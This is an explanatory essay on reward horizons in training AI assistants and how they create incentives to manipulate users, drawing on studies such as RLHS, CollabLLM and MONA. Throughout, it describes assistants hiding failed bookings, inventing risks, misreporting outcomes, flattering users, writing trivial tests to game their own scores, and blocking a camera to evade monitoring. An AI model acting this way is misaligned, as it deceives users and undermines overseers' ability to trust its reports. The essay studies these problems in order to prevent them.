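Most of this behaviour exploits weaknesses that users already have. Williams and colleagues call it feedback gaming, and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as those to a person's values. The user with the false booking has been deceived, but her idea of a good booking has not changed.

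Training on conversations of one or two turns reveals little about whether training on longer ones would produce those deeper changes. Two turns are enough for a lie or an omission to earn a higher reward, but in the rough-draft example, persuading the user to accept lower standards takes more than four. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly compared with one or two. They attribute this to their training method, which they consider too weak an optimiser over that many steps. Unstable training could produce the same result even if longer conversations offered more reward for influence, so the experiment isn't evidence that long horizons are safe.

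## Do measures of task success remove the incentive?

A program comparing the shop's database with the T-shirt customer's request would have found the order that the assistant left unchanged. Task-success signals work like this program. If $g$ is the goal the user states at the start and $y$ is the result at the end, such as a set of bookings, the reward is

$$R = C(y, g)$$

where $C$ is a fixed check. As with the recorded goal in the rough-draft example, the user's final state of mind isn't an input, so lowering her standards gains nothing unless it also improves $y$ by the standards she started with.

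With a fixed check of task success, the assistant gets no reward for changing what counts as success, but it can still be rewarded for influencing users when the result depends on their cooperation. For example, if a user hesitates over a booking that fits her original request, the assistant can earn the reward by falsely claiming that only two seats are left.

### What the check has to satisfy

Suppose a user in Paris is going to a wedding in Palermo. She doesn't want to fly, so she asks an assistant to book the journey by train. A program checks the tickets. The assistant finds valid tickets for 40% of such train requests and for 95% of requests for a flight. (These figures are invented.)

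The developer has to record the user's goal before the assistant can influence it. This is difficult because first messages leave things out, and the assistant's questions help fill the gaps. When someone is planning a trip, "Have you ruled out flying?" and "You wouldn't mind flying, would you?" may get different answers from the same person. CollabLLM avoids the problem by giving its simulated user a complete goal in advance. With real users, the developer could use a fixed form to collect dates, budget and transport preferences before the conversation starts, although some people won't have thought about these yet.

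The check also has to examine the result, not the user's opinion of it. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the two can differ, using agents that operate a web browser for simulated users. Some tasks, such as ordering food or sending an email, took place on copies of real websites, where a program inspected the final state and scored 800 runs as failures. In 56% of these failed runs, the simulated user thought the task was done when the agent reported back. That fell to 27% after the users saw what had changed on the site.

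Some of these "failures" were cases in which the user had asked the agent to stop early. But in 205 failures without such a request, users were more satisfied when the agent had misreported the outcome (3.47 out of 5, against 3.13 when it had not). A developer who only asks users whether the task is done would reward some of those false reports.

Finally, the developer has to count abandoned tasks as failures. Suppose half of all travellers want a train and half want a flight, and an assistant that tries to serve them all succeeds 67.5% of the time. If the developer scores only finished conversations, an assistant that frustrates the train travellers until they leave will score 95%. If every abandoned conversation counts as a failure, that assistant will score 47.5%, which is lower than if it had tried to serve everyone.

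### One journey under two rules

People change their minds, so a developer may prefer to define success as completing whatever the user asks for last. Before searching for trains to Palermo, the assistant now warns that strikes will probably ruin the journey, although nobody has announced a strike. If a share $q$ of users switch to a flight, the success rate is

$$0.95\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.55\,q$$

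With $q = 0.7$, the success rate rises from 40% to 78.5%, although the assistant has become no better at finding trains or flights. If the developer instead scores against the first request, a flight counts as a failure and the success rate is $0.4\,(1-q)$, or 12%, so the false warning lowers the rate by 28 percentage points.

Now suppose the user has only two free days and doesn't realise that the train takes more than a day each way. The assistant tells her, and she sensibly chooses to fly. If the same share of users switch, both rules score this honest explanation the same as the invented strikes.

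| What the assistant does | Success by the first request | Success by the last request |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for trains without comment | 40% | 40% |
| Invents a risk of strikes | 12% | 78.5% |
| Explains how long the train takes | 12% | 78.5% |

Neither rule depends on whether the information that changed her mind was true. Scoring by the first request also rewards the assistant for withholding the travel time. If she had planned the trip alone, a timetable would have shown her the problem, so an assistant that keeps her from finding out is influencing her too. The poet whose assistant held him to his original ambition was in a similar position.

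It helps to record the user's purpose and priorities instead of a particular plan. If the record says that she must reach a wedding, has two free days and would rather not fly, a flight can still satisfy it. But she can't foresee every exception, and a broad purpose gives the assistant more room to argue that an easier plan will do.

### Goals that change for good reasons

Even a carefully recorded goal can go out of date over months. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks about their preferences before and after events they had planned. For each event, participants rated six preferences it might affect. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of those ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This figure includes any large shifts that would have happened without the event.

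The same team tested whether assistants notice such changes. They generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Life events changed some of the users' preferences during that time, but the users did not state the new ones. The best of 25 models chose the reply that fitted the user's current preferences 52.8% of the time, on questions selected to be hard to answer without the history. When models were wrong about a changed preference, all 25 picked the outdated one more often than they would have if their errors were evenly spread. In a smaller test with two newer models, adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for one model and 11 for the other.

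Asking users again is therefore better than hoping the assistant will notice. However, a new answer can result from a new job or from months of steering by the assistant, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which.

In a simulation, the developer can control what causes the user's requirements to change. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote five travel tasks in which the user may revise a requirement. In one, the hotel budget falls from 1,200 to 800 yuan, and in another, a dinner party grows from two people to six. The assistant's last recommendation has to fit the latest requirement. Because the researchers wrote the changes in advance, the assistant can't earn credit by talking the user into an easier request. Of the 19 models in the main comparison, 14 succeeded in all 30 conversations.

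Training on such tasks could teach an assistant to adapt when a user changes plans, without rewarding it for causing the change. But it wouldn't teach the assistant to explain how long the train to Palermo takes, because the simulated users never change their minds in response to an explanation.

### Letting users see the outcome before they rate it

A developer can also keep the user's judgement as the reward but collect it only after the user knows what happened. Real outcomes may be slow to arrive or harmful, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate them in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation).

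The main setting is an online shop. A customer needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution and can choose from three. The chatbot can see all their features, but the customer has to ask. During training, a language model plays the customer, talks to two chatbots, decides what to buy from each and says which service was better. In ordinary RLHF, it compares the services immediately after deciding what to buy. In RLHS, it first learns whether the product it bought meets its requirement.

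The researchers evaluate the result with a measure they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scores 1. True utility measures task success against a goal fixed in advance, but the training reward is still the simulated customer's opinion.

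The method depends on keeping the simulated outcome separate from the conversation. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the chat, $s$ the actual state of the world, including the television's features, and $U(s, z)$ the utility she can expect when she acts on what she believes. An immediate rating reflects the first of these values, while a rating in hindsight aims at the second:

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big] \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^{W}}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

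Here $b$ is the customer's belief about the world, and $P^{W}$ is the corresponding estimate from the model that simulates the outcome. If the chatbot falsely claims that a cheap television has 8K resolution, $b$ changes and the immediate rating rises. $P^{W}$ doesn't change, because the simulating model is never given the chat. The conversation can affect the outcome only through what the customer buys. If the model were given the chat, it might simulate the delivery of an 8K television, and lying would be rewarded again.

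The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose it wrongly reports an unsuitable television as suitable 20% of the time, and ratings match true utility, with a suitable purchase worth 1 and an unsuitable one worth -1. The lie then gets an average rating of $0.2 \cdot 1 + 0.8 \cdot (-1) = -0.6$, while admitting that nothing fits gets 0.

Liang and colleagues tested using the small assistant's own model to simulate outcomes. True utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when a much larger model simulated them and −0.71 with immediate ratings. Simulation errors can still matter if they consistently favour certain products. For example, if the simulation always overrates one brand, an assistant can learn to recommend that brand without misleading anyone about its features.

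The researchers then recruited 200 people to act as shoppers. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Immediate feedback (RLHF) | Hindsight (RLHS) |
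|---|---|---|
| Rating after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. The differences in the other rows are too large to be chance variation among participants. However, the study used only ten shopping scenarios with prewritten chatbot replies, so it sampled people much more widely than it sampled the chatbots' behaviour. Participants also shopped for an assigned requirement, not for something they wanted.

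This assigned requirement also limits what the study can show about influence. Suppose the chatbot convinces a customer that nobody can see the difference between 4K and 8K. She buys a 4K television, finds it exactly as described and gives it a good rating even in hindsight. Seeing the outcome corrects her beliefs about the television, but she judges it by what she now wants. True utility would count the purchase as a failure because it uses her original requirement for 8K, even if the chatbot was right and she didn't need it.

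A chatbot can also conceal information when the outcome reveals only part of what matters. In one failure the researchers report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight presented the more expensive one as the only match. After buying it, the customer learned, correctly, that its racks were adjustable, but not what the other model cost. The formula still gives the purchase a score of 0.81.

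### Completed tasks that didn't serve the user

A success check that persuasion can't affect can still miss some of what the user needs. Deng and colleagues scored task success separately from whether the assistant met needs that the user had expressed, such as a wish for plain language or examples. They gave 20 models the same tasks with different simulated users. Among the coding conversations scored for needs, 4,594 ended with a program that passed its tests. In 43.8% of these, the assistant left at least one need partly or wholly unmet. The share was 22.3% for a user who wanted detailed professional code and 66.7% for one who wanted plain language. In one case, the program was correct, but the assistant wrongly explained the purpose of a subtraction that the user was trying to understand.

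Web agents in PersonaCUABench show a similar gap between task success and user ratings. Li and colleagues took 74 tasks from existing benchmarks and had simulated users request them in their own words, but still checked success against the original instructions. In the 646 runs where the agent met every requirement, the user gave the top rating only 62.7% of the time and a rating of 3 or lower 25.9% of the time. When the agent received the original instruction instead, 84.1% of fully successful runs got the top rating. Language models supplied the ratings in both benchmarks, so these figures are evidence of a gap but don't establish its size among real users.

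An agent can also fail a check for doing what the user asked. One simulated user wanted to hire a freelancer but asked the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending an offer. The agent stopped before sending it, and she rated the result 5 out of 5, but the check recorded a failure because there was no offer. In 343 runs on action tasks, an agent scored lower with a simulated person's request than with the original instruction, and requested stops like this one explain 138 of them. Training on this check would teach the agent to send the offer without her approval, or to persuade her that she doesn't need to review it.

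The main travel tasks in PersonaChatBench have the same problem. The assistant scores up to 1 for each flight, hotel or other choice it records, and 0 for a wrong choice or none. Deng and colleagues describe a traveller who wanted to keep a flight and a hotel provisional because one detail was unconfirmed. The assistant did as she asked and scored 0. In another conversation, an assistant recorded a rental car when the traveller had asked only to see an option. It got full marks for the task but none for meeting her needs. A third assistant, given that task, asked for confirmation before recording anything and scored well on both measures.

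Across the 19 models in the main comparison, those with higher travel rewards tended to meet fewer of the users' needs (rank correlation −0.63). Deng and colleagues attribute most of this pattern to users who wanted a brief reason and a chance to respond before a final choice. They therefore left the travel reward out of their comparison of task performance across domains.

If a choice has a probability $p$ of being right, and wrong choices and no choice both score 0, recording it pays whenever $p$ is above zero. On the scale that Liang and colleagues use, a wrong purchase costs 1, so buying the cheapest product that seems suitable is worth

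$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

and pays only if $p$ is above 1/2. An unfinished task therefore has to count, but it shouldn't count as much against the assistant as a wrong result. The developer also has to distinguish a user who asked for time from one who gave up, and the transcript won't always show which she is.

### Which tasks have a usable check

The best candidates are tasks whose requirements someone can write down beforehand and whose results a program can check soon afterwards. Examples are code with tests, changes to a customer's orders, bookings with fixed dates and prices, and mathematics problems with known answers. For these tasks, a developer can satisfy all three conditions and reward an assistant for asking a useful question, because it leads to a better result. The check covers only the recorded requirements, so a developer needs separate measures for other things, such as the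 explanation that accompanies the code or whether the assistant respected a user's wish to approve a booking first.

Tests taken after tutoring are also checks of a result, but there the change in the student is the purpose.

Financial advice is a harder case. Deng and colleagues scored it against lists of points that experts expect in a good answer. In one conversation about hedging, a client objected to a recommendation without giving any new facts, and GPT-6 Astra withdrew it. Its score on the experts' list fell from 64.8 to 53.4, but it received full marks for meeting the client's needs. A reward based on the list would discourage giving in like this. But the list reflects the experts' view of the right answer, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that another recommendation might also be valid. An assistant trained with this reward could learn to argue a client out of a reasonable objection.

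Only parts of a writing task can be checked reliably. A program can count words, and a careful reader can confirm that each claim has a source, but the rest usually has no fixed standard. CollabLLM could measure success in writing because its simulated user's goal was an article that already existed, whereas a real user's essay doesn't exist until she and the assistant have written it. If the developer rewards only the parts that can be checked, the assistant has little incentive to improve the argument or the style.

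People who ask for personal advice often have no goal that a developer could record. Someone who asks whether to leave her job may want help working out what matters to her. If the developer records "keep the job" or "find a better one" as her goal, the developer has answered her question before the conversation starts. The developer could instead wait and record what she decides, but by then the assistant may already have influenced her decision.

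## Where should the horizon end: the turn, the task or the session?

The traveller planning a trip to Palermo may exchange twenty messages with an assistant tonight, buy her ticket tomorrow and return next month to ask about hotels. The developer has to decide how much of this to count when training the assistant on tonight's replies. The horizon can end after the reply itself, after a fixed number of further turns, at the end of the task or at the end of the session.

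| Cut-off | Useful behaviour it can still reward | Influence it can still reward | How a developer sets it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | Clear, correct answers, and questions whose value a rater can foresee | Flattery and clickbait, which pay immediately | Score the reply, then move to a stored prompt |
| Fixed window | Questions that improve the result within a few turns | False confirmations and omissions that raise the next ratings | Simulate a few more turns and add no rewards after them |
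| End of the task | Planning, and early questions that prevent late corrections | Pressure to accept an easier goal, if the user's final opinion counts | Check the result and start a new episode |
| End of the session | Consistent help across several tasks in one sitting | Lowered standards that raise every later rating in the session | End the episode when the conversation ends |

A task can run over many sessions and a session can contain several tasks, so either may be the longer horizon. Ending the horizon at a single turn doesn't remove the incentive to influence users. Carroll and colleagues describe flattery as a product of short-sighted training, in which a model infers from the user's messages what she would like to hear and adapts its reply.

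Stopping the sum of rewards is only part of making a cut. Many training methods use a second network to estimate $V(s)$, the total reward still to come from situation $s$, and train each reply towards the target

$$r_t + \gamma\, c_t\, V(s_{t+1})$$

where $c_t$ is 1 inside the episode and 0 at its last turn. If the developer leaves $c_t$ at 1 when the session ends, and $V$ reflects what users do next week, the last reply tonight earns credit for next week. The developer therefore has to pass no value estimate across the boundary.

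The next episode should also start from a situation that earlier replies haven't affected. This is easy in simulation, because the developer can create a new user. But a real user may come back with beliefs that earlier replies shaped, and those effects continue even if the developer stops crediting the replies for them.

### How much horizon the gains need

The main evidence on window length comes from CollabLLM's experiment with documents. Rewards computed over a reply and the next one to three simulated turns worked better than the same reward computed on the reply alone. Wu and colleagues also tried two simpler immediate rewards, a language model's judgement of helpfulness and task success alone, and neither worked as well as the rewards that included simulated turns.

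Widening the window from one to three turns generally improved the documents and shortened the conversations. Each added turn also requires more simulated messages, so Wu and colleagues chose two turns as a compromise. The experiment supports some look-ahead, but it doesn't show that two turns are enough or where the gains level off.

They used the same window for code and mathematics, but reported the comparison only for documents. Their training conversations were short, averaging between 4.6 and 5.3 turns. In a five-turn conversation, a window of two further turns reaches the end from the third reply onwards, so it covers most of the task. In a fifty-turn project, an early question about structure might prevent a rewrite at turn thirty but earn no reward for it under the same window.

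The document task probably also suits short windows. The simulated user already knows what the finished article should contain, so the assistant can get missing information immediately by asking a question, then use it to improve the next draft. A user who has to try a program at work before she can report what is wrong with it would need a longer window.

Two turns are also enough for some harmful behaviour: in Williams and colleagues' work, a model trained with simulated travellers learned to hide failed bookings in two-turn conversations. A short window mainly rules out influence that takes longer to raise ratings. For example, persuading the grant applicant to accept rough drafts has to continue past four turns before it raises her total rating.

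### A moving window and a fixed ending

A horizon of three turns can mean that an episode ends after three turns or that the system always plans three turns ahead. Carroll and colleagues distinguish these in an appendix as episode length and planning depth. With a fixed episode length, the system has fewer steps left to consider as it approaches the last one. With a fixed planning depth, it looks equally far ahead from every step. Task and session boundaries are fixed endings, while CollabLLM's window moves along with the conversation.

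The difference matters for the grant application. Suppose a developer keeps CollabLLM's window of two further turns but uses the sum of the user's ratings as the reward. Two turns of persuasion rated 0.4 each, followed by one rough draft rated 0.8, add up to 1.6. Three ordinary drafts rated 0.6 each add up to 1.8, so the assistant has no incentive to start persuading her. But suppose she asks how reviewers work, and the honest answer makes the first half of the argument. Then one more turn of persuasion and two rough drafts add up to 2.0, compared with 1.8 for three ordinary drafts. The assistant now has an incentive to finish the argument because the moving window leaves out the ratings of earlier turns.

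If the episode had exactly three turns, only two would remain at that point, and finishing the argument would earn 1.2, the same as leaving her alone. A fixed ending has the weakness already seen with clickbait, which earns the most reward at the last step. An assistant that can tell when a user is about to leave has an incentive to save its most flattering reply for then.

There is no general rule for choosing a safe intermediate horizon. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which the system has an incentive to influence the user at every odd horizon and no even one. The case is contrived, but it means that a developer who has tested horizons of two and four turns can't assume that three is safe.

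### Rewards chosen because people come back

A developer can stop assigning credit at the end of a reply and still train the assistant on a reward chosen because it predicts what users do the following week. Users give hearts to Meta AI messages during the conversation, but Han and colleagues chose hearts partly for their link with retention. For each ten-point rise in the rate at which a new user gave hearts, the odds of returning in the second week were 8% higher. The link held after they controlled for how much the person used the chatbot on the first day. Training never used second-week behavior directly, but the researchers took it into account when they compared signals and preferred one that predicted it.

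In Meta's case this leak was probably tiny. Training on hearts added at most about 280 hearts per million messages, or 0.028 percentage points. Even if giving hearts caused people to return, which the correlation can't establish, the added hearts would be expected to raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images, has used the method more systematically, though in a recommender rather than an assistant. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that preceded a lasting rise in use. They took people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks and tried to predict which of them would be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, as about 4% were. From roughly a thousand candidate measures,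 they selected behaviours such as saving images and exploring chains of related images.

One of the resulting rewards adds up actions such as downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation, until the session ends. In live tests, it raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and the number of weekly active users by 0.1%. The reward therefore affected how many people came back, even though it included nothing that happened after the session. They may have come back because the recommendations were more useful, so the result isn't evidence of harm.

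Another of Pinterest's rewards, which concerns people's interests more directly, doubled the weight of training examples in which someone engaged with content unlike their established interests. In a test, the share of weekly users who used the app for two or more purposes rose by 0.18%. The test doesn't show whether people developed new interests or the app found old ones it had missed, but the system is rewarded in either case.

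The same team also found that a short test can miss a later loss. It first penalised images that people opened and left within a second. Overall results improved, but longer measurement showed engagement and retention falling among less regular users, so the team had to set a different threshold for them. A developer who evaluates an assistant only within a session would miss such a loss.

### What memory carries over

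Memory has a similar effect without any reward for returning. *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) gave each simulated user three preferences about how to be helped, such as short answers with the main points at the end. Each user worked through 20 problems, one per session. After every session the assistant wrote notes about the user, and it received them at the start of the next.

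Mehri and colleagues trained the note-taking by having a language model compare the notes with the messages in which the user had insisted on a preference. The reward depended only on the session that had just ended, but the benefit appeared in later sessions. With a small Qwen model, adding memory lowered task success by 1.03% before training and raised it by 3.43% afterward. Across the models they tested, most of the improvement came in the early sessions. Memory also improved collaboration in a study of 19 people who each completed three sessions.

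The benchmark may exaggerate the benefit, because its simulated users never use correct information presented in the wrong style, though real people often can. Still, it shows that some gains across sessions require memory but not a longer horizon. Training rewards a note for matching what the user said, whether or not the note makes her easier to please in later sessions.

Other recent methods do extend credit across sessions. In *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* (2026), when the system decides to store a memory, it keeps that decision in a buffer until a later session uses the memory. It then credits the decision according to the quality of the later reply. *Memory-R2* (2026) also assigns credit across sessions, and aims to do so fairly when different training runs have stored different memories and therefore start a session from different states.

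If the later quality score is a user's rating, this credit rewards the assistant for remembering whatever helps to raise ratings, including that the user is easily reassured. It would reward the assistant for making her easier to reassure only if the developer also passed it back to the assistant's replies.

*MemBuilder* (2026), by contrast, shortens the horizon. Earlier methods gave a single reward at the end of a series of sessions, sometimes dozens, which taught the model little about any one memory. To give a clearer training signal, MemBuilder tests the memory after each session by having a model answer prepared questions from it. This also brings most of the credit back inside the session.

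*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a reward model to consider notes from earlier sessions when it scores a reply. This is a sensible way to respect lasting preferences. But if an assistant has talked the grant applicant out of using sources and recorded that she doesn't need them, the reward model may give her next unsourced draft a higher score. That score gives the assistant no incentive to repeat the persuasion as long as no credit goes back to the earlier session, but the applicant still gets a weaker application.

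### How retraining lengthens the horizon

Credit can also return less obviously, when a developer keeps retraining the system on its own results. This is how the recommenders of Carroll and colleagues come to plan over a whole session. In a ten-turn session on the grant application, for example, a predictor estimates the total rating for the rest of the session for each possible reply, and the system always uses the reply with the highest prediction.

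In the first round of data, the assistant sometimes argues for one turn but rarely for two. The predictor learns that starting the argument lowers the session's total from 6.0 to 5.8. But in the few sessions with a second turn of argument, that turn raised the remaining total from 5.4 to 6.8, so the new system finishes the argument whenever it has begun. As long as a few sessions still include a first turn of argument, starting the argument will lead to a total of 7.2 in the next round of data, and the retrained system will start it itself.

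The system chose the reply with the best estimated outcome, and retraining improved those estimates. It never searched through sequences of replies. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon is the longest one in any measure the system optimises. If the predictor estimates visits over the next month, the horizon is a month, even if each conversation is short. They add that accurate predictions are hard to obtain in practice, and that the proof leaves out the filters and changing conditions of real recommenders.

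Even a reward with no long-term measure can lead a system to influence its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that change the data they will later receive, for example by changing what their users like. They call an incentive hidden if the system wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited training. They worry that a small change to the training procedure can make the system start acting on it.

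One test uses two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other does not vary at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and removes $\sigma^2$ from it later, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the other number. Training only on present error does not count that later reduction, so the system predicts zero even when $\sigma^2$ is large.

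Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several systems side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each system still learned only from its present error, but those that happened to make their later work easier did better in the comparison and were copied, which exposed the incentive. A second test, in which a system plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, gave a similar result. In a simulated news recommender, the same procedure made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations change users, it doesn't measure how strong the effect is on real users.

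When assistant developers test several versions on live users and keep the one that people use most, they can select for effects that span many conversations. Even if every version learned only from single replies, a month-long test favours one whose early conversations make people more satisfied with later ones. A strict next-turn reward therefore does not guarantee a next-turn horizon unless the developer also considers how versions are chosen.

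As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which moves each system to a different copy of the environment before it can benefit from the changes it has made. This worked in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation. For an assistant, it would mean giving a user a different version at each visit. That could stop one version from gaining an advantage over another, but it would do little if the developer pooled all the conversations to train a single successor, which would benefit from the influence every version had had on users.

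They also point out that hiding an incentive has an advantage over penalising change, because an assistant that gains nothing by changing a user's preferences has no reason to preserve them either. The traveller is therefore free to change her mind about the train to Palermo once she knows how long it takes.

### Tasks that last for weeks

For a task that fits into one sitting and has a usable check, the end of the task is the best of the four cut-offs. The reward then includes the full benefit of a useful question, and the check doesn't depend on the user's opinion, which the assistant may have changed. Without such a check, a window of two or three turns is easier to defend because it keeps at least part of CollabLLM's gain and leaves little time for slow persuasion to raise the reward.

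The argument for the task boundary weakens when the task is long. The runner's marathon preparation takes ten weeks, which at six turns a day is 420 turns before the result is known. In the earlier calculation, persuasion that raised each later rating by only 0.001 needed just over 400 turns to break even. If a developer rewards the sum of the runner's ratings up to the end of this task, even influence this weak has time to increase the total.

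Scoring the race against a recorded goal avoids that problem, but the runner may injure a knee and need to revise the goal, and the assistant could influence the revision.

One compromise is to treat each week as a separate task. On Monday the runner states her goal for the week, and on Sunday a program compares her recorded runs with it. This shortens the horizon to a week only if the developer passes no value estimate from Sunday to Monday. The assistant can still persuade her to set a lower goal next Monday, but it gets no credit for the easier week that follows. It also gets no credit if a cautious first week prevents an injury in the sixth.

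Ending the horizon at each session would lose more. People remember more when they spread their practice over several days. Suppose, using invented figures, that the traveller has half an hour to learn twenty Italian words. If she practises for thirty minutes tonight, she knows 18 at the end and 6 a month later. If she practises for ten minutes on each of three days, she knows 10 tonight and 14 a month later. A reward that ends with tonight's session would be higher for the first plan, by 18 to 10.

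Advice about habits has the same problem. An assistant might suggest that the runner start with fifteen easy minutes every other morning, and the value of that advice depends on whether she is still running in March. Tonight's session includes only her reaction, and she may react more warmly to a more exciting plan. To reward the better advice, a developer can include later sessions in the reward and accept that this gives the assistant more scope to influence her, or have someone judge the suggestion tonight.

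## Can rewards for single steps keep the gains without the incentive?

Suppose an assistant suggests running for fifteen easy minutes every other morning. One developer might ask a running coach to rate how useful the suggestion is. Another might train a model on past conversations to predict whether the suggestion will keep the person running. Both scores are process rewards because each applies to a single step, and the assistant can learn from either one months before anyone knows whether the person kept running. But the model will give a high score to anything that has kept people running, including making them feel guilty about a missed morning, while the coach will give a high score only to suggestions the coach thinks are good.

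The prediction is a process reward derived from outcomes. The coach's score is an approval reward, which an overseer sets according to how useful she expects a step to be, without observing what it leads to. Developers usually add rewards for single steps because one score at the end of a long conversation makes it hard to tell which replies helped. Both kinds address that problem, but only an approval reward also changes what the assistant gains from influencing the user.

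### Denser feedback can leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one large family of step rewards has no effect on which policy is best. The developer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, which can be any function of the situation $s$, such as how much of an application is finished. Each step then earns its ordinary reward plus the change in the potential:

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

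Over a conversation of $H$ turns, the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,t-1}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^{H}\Phi(s_{H+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

If the developer sets the potential to zero once the conversation is over, the step rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_1)$, which is fixed before the assistant writes anything. Every policy's total reward shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. An influence incentive is a property of the best policies, so feedback of this form neither creates nor removes one.

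This holds even if the developer uses the potential $\Phi$ to punish influence. In the ten-turn conversation about the grant application, let $\Phi$ be 0 while the user keeps her standards and −2 once the assistant has talked her out of them, with $\gamma = 1$.

| What the assistant does | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turns 3–9, each | Turn 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
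| Persuades her, ratings only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Persuades her, potential added | 0.4 | −1.6 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 7.2 |

The assistant loses reward to the penalty in the second turn and gets it back in the last. If it didn't get it back, persuasion would earn a total of 5.2 and would no longer be the better-rewarded choice. But the reward would then be an ordinary penalty, which the theorem doesn't cover, and the developer would have to be able to recognise the persuasion. Shaping that returns the penalty can help a system learn faster, so the system may also learn sooner that persuasion increases its reward.

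The cancellation happens only if the assistant maximises the sum of step rewards over the conversation. If the developer trains each reply only on its own step reward, nothing cancels, and what the assistant learns depends on the choice of step reward.

### MONA: a short horizon with an overseer's foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, build a training method on this. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In situation $s$, training favours the action

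$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a}\,\big(r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)\big)$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the approval reward, an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves what can happen later. No later reward appears in the formula. The assistant can still learn to plan or to ask questions, provided that the overseer sees the point of each step when it is taken.

The causal argument in the MONA paper uses a diagram with arrows from each action to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control some quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to a reward for that action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later situation to every later reward. Theorem 3.1 shows that the only things a MONA agent has an incentive to control are the immediate situation and the two rewards for the current step.

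In the grant example, the assistant's argument leads the user to believe that reviewers never check sources, and she then gives better ratings. Ordinary training on her ratings rewards the argument for those later ratings. MONA does not, so the assistant gets no reward for changing her belief. It still has an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval, for instance by making a step look more promising than it is. The user is therefore a poor choice of overseer, since her opinion would again determine the reward and the assistant could change it.

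The paper also shows that if the overseer's approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the ordinary objective. Farquhar and colleagues present this as proof that the method need not reduce performance. But such approval can also restore the incentive to influence users, because an overseer who perfectly predicted the applicant's ratings would give the highest score to persuading her. The developer therefore has to ask the overseer whether a step will help her submit a fully sourced application, not whether it will raise her ratings.

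### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a programming problem in ordinary language, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. Another language model scored each test from 0 to 1 on whether it was valid and correct, but not on whether the tests covered the problem. The program's score was mainly the share of the model's own tests that it passed, and the test score counted a tenth as much.

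Suppose the model writes tests and then a program that decides whether a triangle has two equal sides. Ten correct tests whose answer is always "yes" earn 0.1, the same as ten varied ones. If the program passes 60% of the varied tests (an invented figure), the total reward is 0.7. A program that always answers "yes" passes all the easy tests, for a total of 1.1. Ordinary training adds up the rewards for both steps and so favours the easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the 0.1 for the tests, which favours neither set.

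Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times with the same scores. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on tests it had not written. The MONA models had lower measured rewards but wrote better programs. MONA did not reward varied tests, so this result also depended on the model already having some tendency to write them.

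Another experiment used a simulated grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The episode is supposed to end when the camera detects the first box falling in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in for a reward of 2. This increases its total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra moves. An agent that optimised far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the fully short-sighted MONA agent did not.

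In the gridworld, the researchers also simulated poor foresight by adding noise to the approval. The agent then needed a longer optimisation horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon still gave good performance without the trick. This was a favourable test, though, because the researchers computed the approval from a policy that already did the task as intended, and a developer who has such a policy has solved much of the problem.

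### Approval that depends on outcomes

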